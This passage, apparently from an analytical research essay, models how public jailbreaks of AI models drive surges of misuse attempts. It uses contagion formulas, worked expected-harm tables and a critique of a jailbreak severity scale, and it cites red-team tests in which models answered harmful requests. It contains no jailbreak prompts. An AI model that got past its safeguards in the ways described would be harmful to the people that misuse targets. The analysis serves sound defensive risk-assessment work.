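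Tech Against Terrorism used even less effort in its tests, sending 27 models single requests based on real terrorist cases, with no follow-up. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that 32% of the more than 2,300 requests produced usable information. Downloadable models with their safeguards removed complied with almost every request, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organization.

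The effect of a new jailbreak depends on how many people want help with an attack but can't yet get it. If 100 people want help and 80 can already get it, a new jailbreak can add at most 20, an increase of a quarter. If only five can already get it, the number could rise to 100, a twentyfold increase. The tests by GAO and Tech Against Terrorism suggest that conventional attacks are closer to the first case, in which most people who want help can already get it. But the tests measure only what the models will provide, not how many people are asking.

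Misuse of the most capable models may be closer to contagious bursts. GAO asked about attacks with explosives, drones and firearms, and much of that information has long been available elsewhere. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards around advanced hacking, and nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for it when it returned in July. A technique that unlocked its full hacking ability would give attackers something they could not get from a weaker model. The severity scale that Anthropic proposed after the suspension similarly gives a jailbreak a lower score if existing tools can already do what it unlocks.

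The Grok wave is a more serious problem for the argument. Tools for making sexual images of real people were already plentiful in 2025, including dedicated apps, websites and forums. Conger and her coauthors note that one of the largest forums had hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. Anyone determined to make such an image could already do so, yet when Grok made it possible with one public reply, people made millions of these images within days.

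Fontana and his coauthors explain that someone who wanted such an image used to have to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, a single request did all of this. Each of the old steps was easy enough for a determined person but enough trouble to stop someone who was only curious, so the number of available tools would have been a poor predictor of the wave.

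A published jailbreak could have a similar effect if it replaced 12 hours of trial and error with a few minutes. That matters most for harassment and simple fraud, which attract many people with a passing interest. Twelve hours of work will not deter someone who is ready to spend months on an attack, so the argument that jailbreaks are already plentiful is much stronger for effortful misuse with the current public models. The forum discussions of 2025 support this, since many members doubted that AI would help them even without safeguards.

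### False clusters in incident databases

Researchers who want more cases than companies publish can turn to public databases of AI incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that had recorded about 19,000 incidents and hazards by November 2026. The OECD collects them from news articles, so the dates and numbers depend on what journalists cover and when.

OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is dated 23 January, but the images it describes appeared between 29 December and 9 January. An analyst relying on the entry's date would conclude that the wave began after X had restricted the feature. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days after the Cambridge study of Boko Haram came out. If the study prompted the entry,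 as seems likely, the entry's date makes several years of training and use look like a single event.

The AI Incident Database, run by a separate group, numbers each incident when its editors add it. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the editors added 148 incidents from May through July 2026. A graph of incidents by the date they were added would mainly show how active the editors were.

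Even when the dates are correct, changes in news attention can create clusters in the database. Suppose there are ten independent misuse attempts every month, and journalists normally report one in ten. Then a shocking case leads editors to assign reporters to the subject, and for one month journalists report half of all attempts. The database will show an average of one attempt in each ordinary month and five in the month of heavier coverage.

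Over a year, the monthly counts would have a variance-to-mean ratio of about 1.9. Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula would convert this to a branching ratio of 0.28, almost exactly what Towers and her coauthors estimated for mass killings, although nobody in the example imitated anyone. The false burst would also come right after a famous case, when an analyst would expect copycats.

News attention can also hide real bursts. The monitor's entry on Grok counts about three million images as a single incident. And once chatbots have been used in enough attacks, journalists may stop mentioning them, which would make misuse appear to decline.

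An analyst can correct for some of this by dating each entry by the attempt instead of the article, and by merging entries about the same event. She can also check whether reports of unrelated AI incidents, such as accidents with self-driving cars, rose in the same weeks. If they did, journalists were probably paying more attention to AI in general. She still can't count the attempts that nobody reported.

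### Missing time series

No one seems to have published a time series of misuse attempts for any major AI model. The closest substitutes are the daily counts of Grok images around New Year and the daily shares that Fontana and his coauthors measured from 19 February. Both cover only Grok, with a gap of several weeks between them. They also count only the images Grok made, not the requests it refused, so they would miss a burst of failed attempts.

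AI companies could fill this gap without revealing anything useful to attackers. They could publish weekly counts of the accounts they banned for each kind of misuse, dated by the first harmful request instead of the ban. If a company normally banned 20 accounts a week for attempted fraud and the number jumped to 40 after someone published a jailbreak, the rise would be hard to attribute to chance, which alone would produce such a week less than once in 300 years. The company would also have to report whether it had searched harder that week. Attempts to build weapons are much rarer, so several companies would probably have to pool their records for years.

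## Expected harm after a public jailbreak under each view

Clustering can raise expected harm when the chance of success varies, because attempts may bunch together while the safeguards are down. If every attempt has the same chance of success and does the same damage, clustering alone does not change expected harm.

### Attempts that coincide with a jailbreak

Let $N$ be the number of attempts in a randomly chosen month, and $p$ the chance that an attempt made in that month succeeds. The expected number of successes in the month is

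$$E[Np]=E[N]\,E[p]+\mathrm{Cov}(N,p) .$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(N,p)$, is the average of $(N-E[N])(p-E[p])$. It is positive if attempts tend to be likelier to succeed in months with more attempts, and zero if $N$ and $p$ have no linear relationship. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success leaves out the covariance.

Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of success in eleven months of the year and a 5% chance in the remaining month, when a jailbreak is public. With one attempt every month, the expected number of successes is 11 × 1% + 5%, or 0.16. If seven of the 12 attempts fall in the jailbreak month and five in the rest of the year, the expected number is 5 × 1% + 7 × 5%, or 0.40. Expected harm is two and a half times as high, although the number of attempts and the quality of the safeguards are the same. The difference of 0.24 is 12 times the covariance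 between the number of attempts in a month and that month's chance of success, which is 0.02.

Clustering raises the expected harm only if the attempts tend to cluster in the jailbroken month. If the month with seven attempts is random, it has a one in twelve chance of being the jailbroken one, and otherwise the expected number of successes is slightly below 0.14. The average over both possibilities is again 0.16. Imitation unrelated to jailbreaks therefore makes some years worse and others better, but it doesn't raise the average.

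The covariance can also be negative. Some attackers might avoid a published jailbreak because they expect the developer to be watching for it. The expected number of successes would be 0.12 if all 12 attempts avoided the jailbroken month and 0.60 if all 12 fell in it.

### Attempts that the jailbreak adds

So far, we have assumed that the jailbreak only affects the timing of attempts within the year. It may also prompt extra attempts, which may inspire others. We can calculate how many extra attempts to expect before the exposure window closes.

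Suppose the jailbreak directly prompts $S$ attempts on average, after a mean delay of $1/\beta$ days. Each attempt directly triggers $n$ others on average, with the same mean delay. Let $x(t)$ be the expected increase in intensity due to the jailbreak $t$ days after publication. Then $x(0) = S\beta$, because an increase that starts at $S\beta$ and fades at rate $\beta$ produces $S$ attempts in total.

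After that, two things change $x$. The existing increases fade, which lowers it by $\beta x$ a day. Meanwhile extra attempts occur at a rate of $x$ a day, and each raises the intensity by $n\beta$, which adds $n\beta x$ a day. Together,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\beta x+n\beta x=-\beta(1-n)\,x ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x(t)=S\beta\,e^{-\beta(1-n)t} .$$

The expected number of extra attempts by day $w$ is the area under this curve:

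$$A(w)=\int_0^w x(t)\,dt=\frac{S}{1-n}\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-n)w}\right) .$$

Boumezoued and colleagues prove a more general formula for the expected number of cyberattacks. It gives the same answer when we compare the expected counts with and without an initial jump of $S\beta$ in the intensity.

The fraction $S/(1-n)$ is the number of extra attempts if the window never closes, since each of the $S$ attempts starts a cluster with an average size of $1/(1-n)$. The expression in brackets is the share that arrives by day $w$. Imitation raises the total and spreads it over a longer time. At $n=0.5$, the extra attempts take twice as long to die down as without imitation, so an early fix can prevent more of them.

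The formula for $A(w)$ also works for $n$ above 1, when a burst would grow without limit if nobody stopped it. At $n = 1$, it becomes $S\beta w$. A burst in which every attempt inspires more than one other can still have a modest expected size if the developer ends it within a week.

### A worked comparison

Suppose one attempt normally occurs every 30 days, and a jailbreak directly prompts four more, with a mean delay of 10 days. Any attempt that begins during the exposure window has a 5% chance of success. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from data on AI misuse. The table compares a 30-day window with a 7-day one.

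| View | Attempts in 30 days | Expected successes | Attempts in 7 days | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, constant rate | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Shared trigger, $n=0$ | 4.8 | 0.24 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| Shared trigger and contagion, $n=0.5$ | 7.2 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 0.13 |

Most of the increase comes from the shared trigger. Contagion adds half as much again over 30 days but only about a sixth over 7 days, because few people have had time to imitate anyone by then. Early data would therefore do little to distinguish the last two rows. If the same pattern held for casual misuse at a thousand times the scale, the jailbreak would cause about 725 extra attempts in the first two days without imitation and 761 with it, although the eventual totals would be 4,000 and 8,000.

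If the usual rate of one attempt a month already includes imitations, contagion without a shared trigger, where the jailbreak prompts nobody directly, would give the same expected number of successes in 30 days as independence, 0.05. If someone makes a widely reported attempt on the first day and half an imitator follows on average, the expected number, excluding that first attempt, rises to about 0.09.

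A quick fix prevents much more harm if attempts surge. Closing the window after 7 days instead of 30 prevents 0.04 expected successes if attempts are independent, 0.13 with a shared trigger, and 0.23 with contagion as well. A developer who assumes independence would estimate the benefit of a fast response at about a sixth of what a developer who expects contagion would. But even with a 7-day fix, either kind of surge leaves more expected harm than independent attempts do with a 30-day fix, because half of the people whom the jailbreak directly prompts have already started by the seventh day.

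The expected number of successes depends much more on $S$, the number of people a jailbreak would prompt directly, than on $n$. With $S$ at 4 and a 30-day window, raising $n$ from 0 to 0.85, Holden's figure for ransom hijackings, increases the expected number of successes from 0.24 to 0.53. With $n$ at 0, raising $S$ from 0.4 to 40 increases it from 0.07 to 1.95. The available data can't rule out either 0.4 or 40 for a serious jailbreak, so an analyst with limited time should spend most of it estimating $S$.

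A branching ratio of 0.5 may also be too high for this example. In Holden's data, each successful ransom hijacking triggered two further attempts and failures triggered none. If misuse worked the same way, a 5% chance of success would mean a branching ratio of only 0.1. The expected number of successes over 30 days would then be 0.26, barely more than without imitation. A ratio of 0.5 would require each success to inspire ten attempts, or people to copy failures too. Copying failures is plausible if users share partial results in a forum, but less so if they work alone.

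### How long the window stays open

The exposure window depends on how quickly the developer learns of the jailbreak, decides to act, and completes the repair. The hypothetical developer in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues does all three quickly. It pays for reports, searches the internet for new jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if they are cheap enough for a lone attacker to afford. It retrains its models every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it finds. If that always worked, the window would last about a day, and the expected number of successes in the worked example would be 0.02 with or without contagion.

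Real windows are probably longer, since Anthropic had a new classifier ready 18 days after it suspended Fable 5. If the model had stayed online for those 18 days with a jailbreak like the one in the example, the expected number of successes would have been 0.03 with independence, 0.20 with a shared trigger, and 0.27 with contagion. However, the actual bypass was much less useful to attackers than the one in the example, and Anthropic might have worked faster with the model still exposed.

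A developer may also disagree that a jailbreak needs fixing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI companies listen to FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave leads, but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timelines for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A public jailbreak keeps working during such a dispute. In the worked example, a week-long dispute right after publication adds 0.01 expected successes if attempts are independent and 0.13 if they are contagious.

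### The safety case's three-month margin

The safety case gives the developer one month for repairs, and the simulated risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more people to attempt misuse, so a surge in attempts could reduce this margin.

Suppose the risk at any moment is proportional to the number of attempts that began after the jailbreak and have lasted at least two weeks, the minimum time the safety case assumes an attempt needs to succeed. Suppose also that the threshold is 2.5 such attempts, about the number there would be after 90 days at one attempt a month. With the surge from the worked example, the risk would reach the threshold after about 22 days without imitation and 21 days with it. A developer who took the full month would finish more than a week late, when the risk would be about 50% above the threshold without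 imitation and almost twice the threshold with it.

The threshold is an annual rate, so a week above it adds fairly little to the year's expected harm. But the claim in the safety case that the risk stays below the threshold would still be wrong.

The margin shrinks much less if attempts take longer. If nobody can succeed in less than two months, the same surge moves the crossing from day 90 to about day 62, still a month after the repair. No surge, however large, can move the crossing earlier than the day the first newcomers can succeed. The minimum time an attempt needs to succeed is therefore worth estimating carefully. It is easier to study than the number of people a jailbreak would attract, because a developer can time volunteers on a harmless task of similar difficulty.

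This calculation leaves out people who give up and people who were midway through an attempt when the jailbreak appeared. The full simulation includes both, and the surge would be easy to add to it. One line of the published pseudo-code draws the start times of all attempts uniformly over the deployment. For the contagious case, the developer could add an average of eight start times after the jailbreak, with a mean delay of 20 days. This would give the right expected risk but not the right variation between runs, because real imitations would come in clusters.

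### What could make the surge less harmful

Some of the people who respond to a jailbreak would have made an attempt later anyway, but this offsets only a small part of the added harm. Suppose all 3.8 extra attempts in the 30-day window of the shared-trigger case would otherwise have happened later in the year, each with a 1% chance of success. They are five times as likely to succeed during the window, so moving them forward adds 0.19 expected successes then and prevents 0.04 later. The surge therefore adds 0.15 expected successes over the year.

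It matters more whether those people could have got the same help elsewhere. In July, FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. A free jailbreak for another model adds no expected harm from someone who would have paid that much for equally good help, because they already had the higher chance of success.

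This protection disappears as the weaker safeguards improve. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt has a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November. As the average safeguard improves, a working public jailbreak becomes more useful to someone who has no alternative. A developer can therefore face a larger surge after a jailbreak because its competitors have become safer.

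Newcomers may also be less able than the people who would have tried anyway. If imitators in the contagious case succeed only 2% of the time, the expected number of successes over 30 days falls from 0.36 to 0.29. Even if imitators never succeeded, the total would be 0.24, because the people whom the jailbreak prompts directly would still make attempts. If everyone whom the jailbreak attracts, directly or through imitation, has only a 1% chance of success, the total falls to 0.11. Such a low chance could well be realistic for attacks that require laboratory skills, since a person who becomes interested in a weapon because of a social media post is unlikely to be a trained biologist.

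So far, every attempt that begins in the window has had a 5% chance of success, even one that begins the day before the window closes. This is too pessimistic for long attempts, because the fix can cut off the jailbreak's help before they finish. In the next table, which uses a 30-day window, an attempt has the 5% chance only if the jailbreak keeps working for long enough after the attempt begins. Otherwise it has the usual 1% chance.

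| Jailbroken help needed | Independent | Shared trigger | Shared trigger and contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Two weeks | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Two months | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

A one-month window thus removes about four fifths of the expected successes under any of the three views if an attempt needs two months of help. A 7-day window does the same even if an attempt needs only two weeks. The real reduction would be smaller, since a person who loses access after ten days keeps what he has learned, and someone who was nearly finished when the jailbreak appeared may need only a day of help. However, Clymer and colleagues point out that an attacker has to spend time acting on the model's answers, so he may be able to use only a few before daily retraining stops the jailbreak from working.

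A surge might also end sooner because it is large. If a jailbreak circulates privately, the developer may learn of it only by noticing someone use it. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of revealing the jailbreak, and attempts continue until one does. Discovery then takes five attempts on average, whether they are spread over five months or five days. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.25 either way, so the surge adds no expected damage before discovery. It still does more damage while the developer repairs the flaw, because many people are trying at once.

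This offers little protection against a jailbreak that is already public, because the developer can read the same post as the attackers. Heavy use might still persuade a developer that had dismissed the report, or provide more examples for training a classifier.

### What could make it more harmful

The largest expected harm comes from models that the developer can't recall. If someone jailbreaks a model whose weights are public, the jailbreak keeps working on existing copies indefinitely. Over the first 360 days, the worked example gives 0.60 expected successes if attempts are independent, 0.80 with a shared trigger, and 1.00 with contagion. Compared with a 30-day jailbreak window, that is twelve times as many successes if attempts are independent, and about three times as many with a shared trigger or contagion.

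The three views' estimates also get closer together. Contagion gives about seven times as many expected successes as independence over 30 days, but less than twice as many over the year, because the surge ends after a few months while ordinary attempts continue and all benefit from the jailbreak. Each further year adds 0.60 expected successes under every view. For a downloadable model, the long-run number of attempts matters more than their spacing, and the simple yearly estimate works fairly well if it uses the success rate for a jailbroken model.

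Slow, demanding attempts benefit most when a jailbreak stays open, because no fix interrupts them as one would on a hosted model. If an attempt needs two months of help, the expected number of successes with a shared trigger rises from 0.05 when the jailbreak is fixed after 30 days to at least 0.7 over a year without a fix.

A public jailbreak can also keep working on hosted models if the developer doesn't fix it. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

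Suppose the developer blocks a jailbreak after a week, but the fix is incomplete, and a month later someone publishes a variation that works for another week. If each publication directly prompts four people and there is no imitation, the two weeks together produce 0.22 expected successes, compared with 0.17 for a single 14-day window. Two short windows may be worse than one long one because each new post can restart the surge. They would be better if the second post reached the same people and few of them tried again.

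Some people stay interested after a fix. If attempts are contagious and the window lasts 7 days, 5.6 of the eight extra attempts in the example would start after the fix, assuming it deterred no one. At a 1% chance of success each, they would add 0.06 expected successes to the 0.13 from attempts during the window. Many people would presumably give up once they found that the jailbreak no longer worked, but some might look for another model.

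### What the severity scale measures

Developers increasingly decide how fast to respond to a jailbreak by rating its severity. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic drafted after the Fable 5 suspension, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

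Two of the axes, capability gain and breadth, concern what the jailbreak gives an attacker. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever it scores on the other axes. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find this flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

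The other two axes, discoverability and ease of weaponization, concern how quickly the jailbreak could become a problem in practice.

A jailbreak gets the full discoverability score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Techniques that a standard red-team effort can find score in between, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

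To rate ease of weaponization, assessors assume the attacker already knows the technique and ask how much effort and skill in using AI models he still needs to turn it into a working attack. In its earlier outline of the criteria, Anthropic gives a high score to a jailbreak that works on the first or second try with a single prompt, and a low score to one that takes skilled prompting and many retries. Hacking expertise belongs under capability gain rather than here.

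Both axes reflect how many people could make an attempt. Publication can increase the number of people who know a technique from one to a million, and beginners can use a technique if it is easy. An easy technique probably also shortens the delay before people act, which is $1/\beta$ in the formula. Adding the scores is reasonable too. If each level is several times as serious as the last, adding points is roughly like multiplying the underlying factors, as an analyst does when calculating expected harm.

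But neither axis measures how many people want to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak in an obscure technical post and one on the evening news both get the full score for discoverability. Even if both were equally easy to use and gave an attacker the same abilities, one might prompt no attempts and the other forty. The scale also omits $n$, so the score is the same whether or not people are likely to copy the first successful attack.

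In the worked example, the expected number of successes over 30 days ranges from 0.05 to 0.36 for a jailbreak with a single severity score. This sevenfold difference is perhaps one level on a scale where each step means "several times more serious", though the comparison is loose because Anthropic's draft doesn't define the steps more exactly. An error of one level could matter because Anthropic intends to use the rating to decide how to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it plans to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A jailbreak that is rated too low because nobody considered the number of attempts could get a slower response, and a slow response does the most harm when attempts surge.

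Assessors could correct for this by using their power to raise the level. Anthropic's suggested reasons for doing so include an especially dangerous output, a jailbreak that can't be fixed soon, and one that becomes worse in combination with others. The second reason partly covers the problem, because a jailbreak that can't be fixed soon stays usable for longer. An expected surge isn't on the list, but the list is open-ended. Anthropic's outline does mention active use in its example of the most severe class, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but by then the developer would be reacting to the surge instead of forecasting it.

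The scale is also limited to cyber misuse. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, and the scale has no category for sexual images of real people. A passing interest is enough to prompt these kinds of misuse, as the Grok wave showed, so the number of attempts can change fastest where the scale doesn't apply. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system that also grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*), but those three criteria have the same gap.

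Software security offers a possible solution. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares jailbreak ratings with three systems for software flaws. Of these, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use it within the next 30 days. Companies can use both scores to patch a moderately severe flaw first if attackers are much more likely to use it.

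A similar forecast for jailbreaks would ideally estimate the number of attempts, not only the chance of at least one. In the worked example, the chance of at least one attempt in 30 days is 63% if the jailbreak attracts nobody and 99% with a shared trigger, but the expected number of attempts is almost five times as high with the trigger. EPSS can learn from years of records of which flaws attackers used and when. AI companies would first have to collect such records for jailbreaks, including the many that nobody used.
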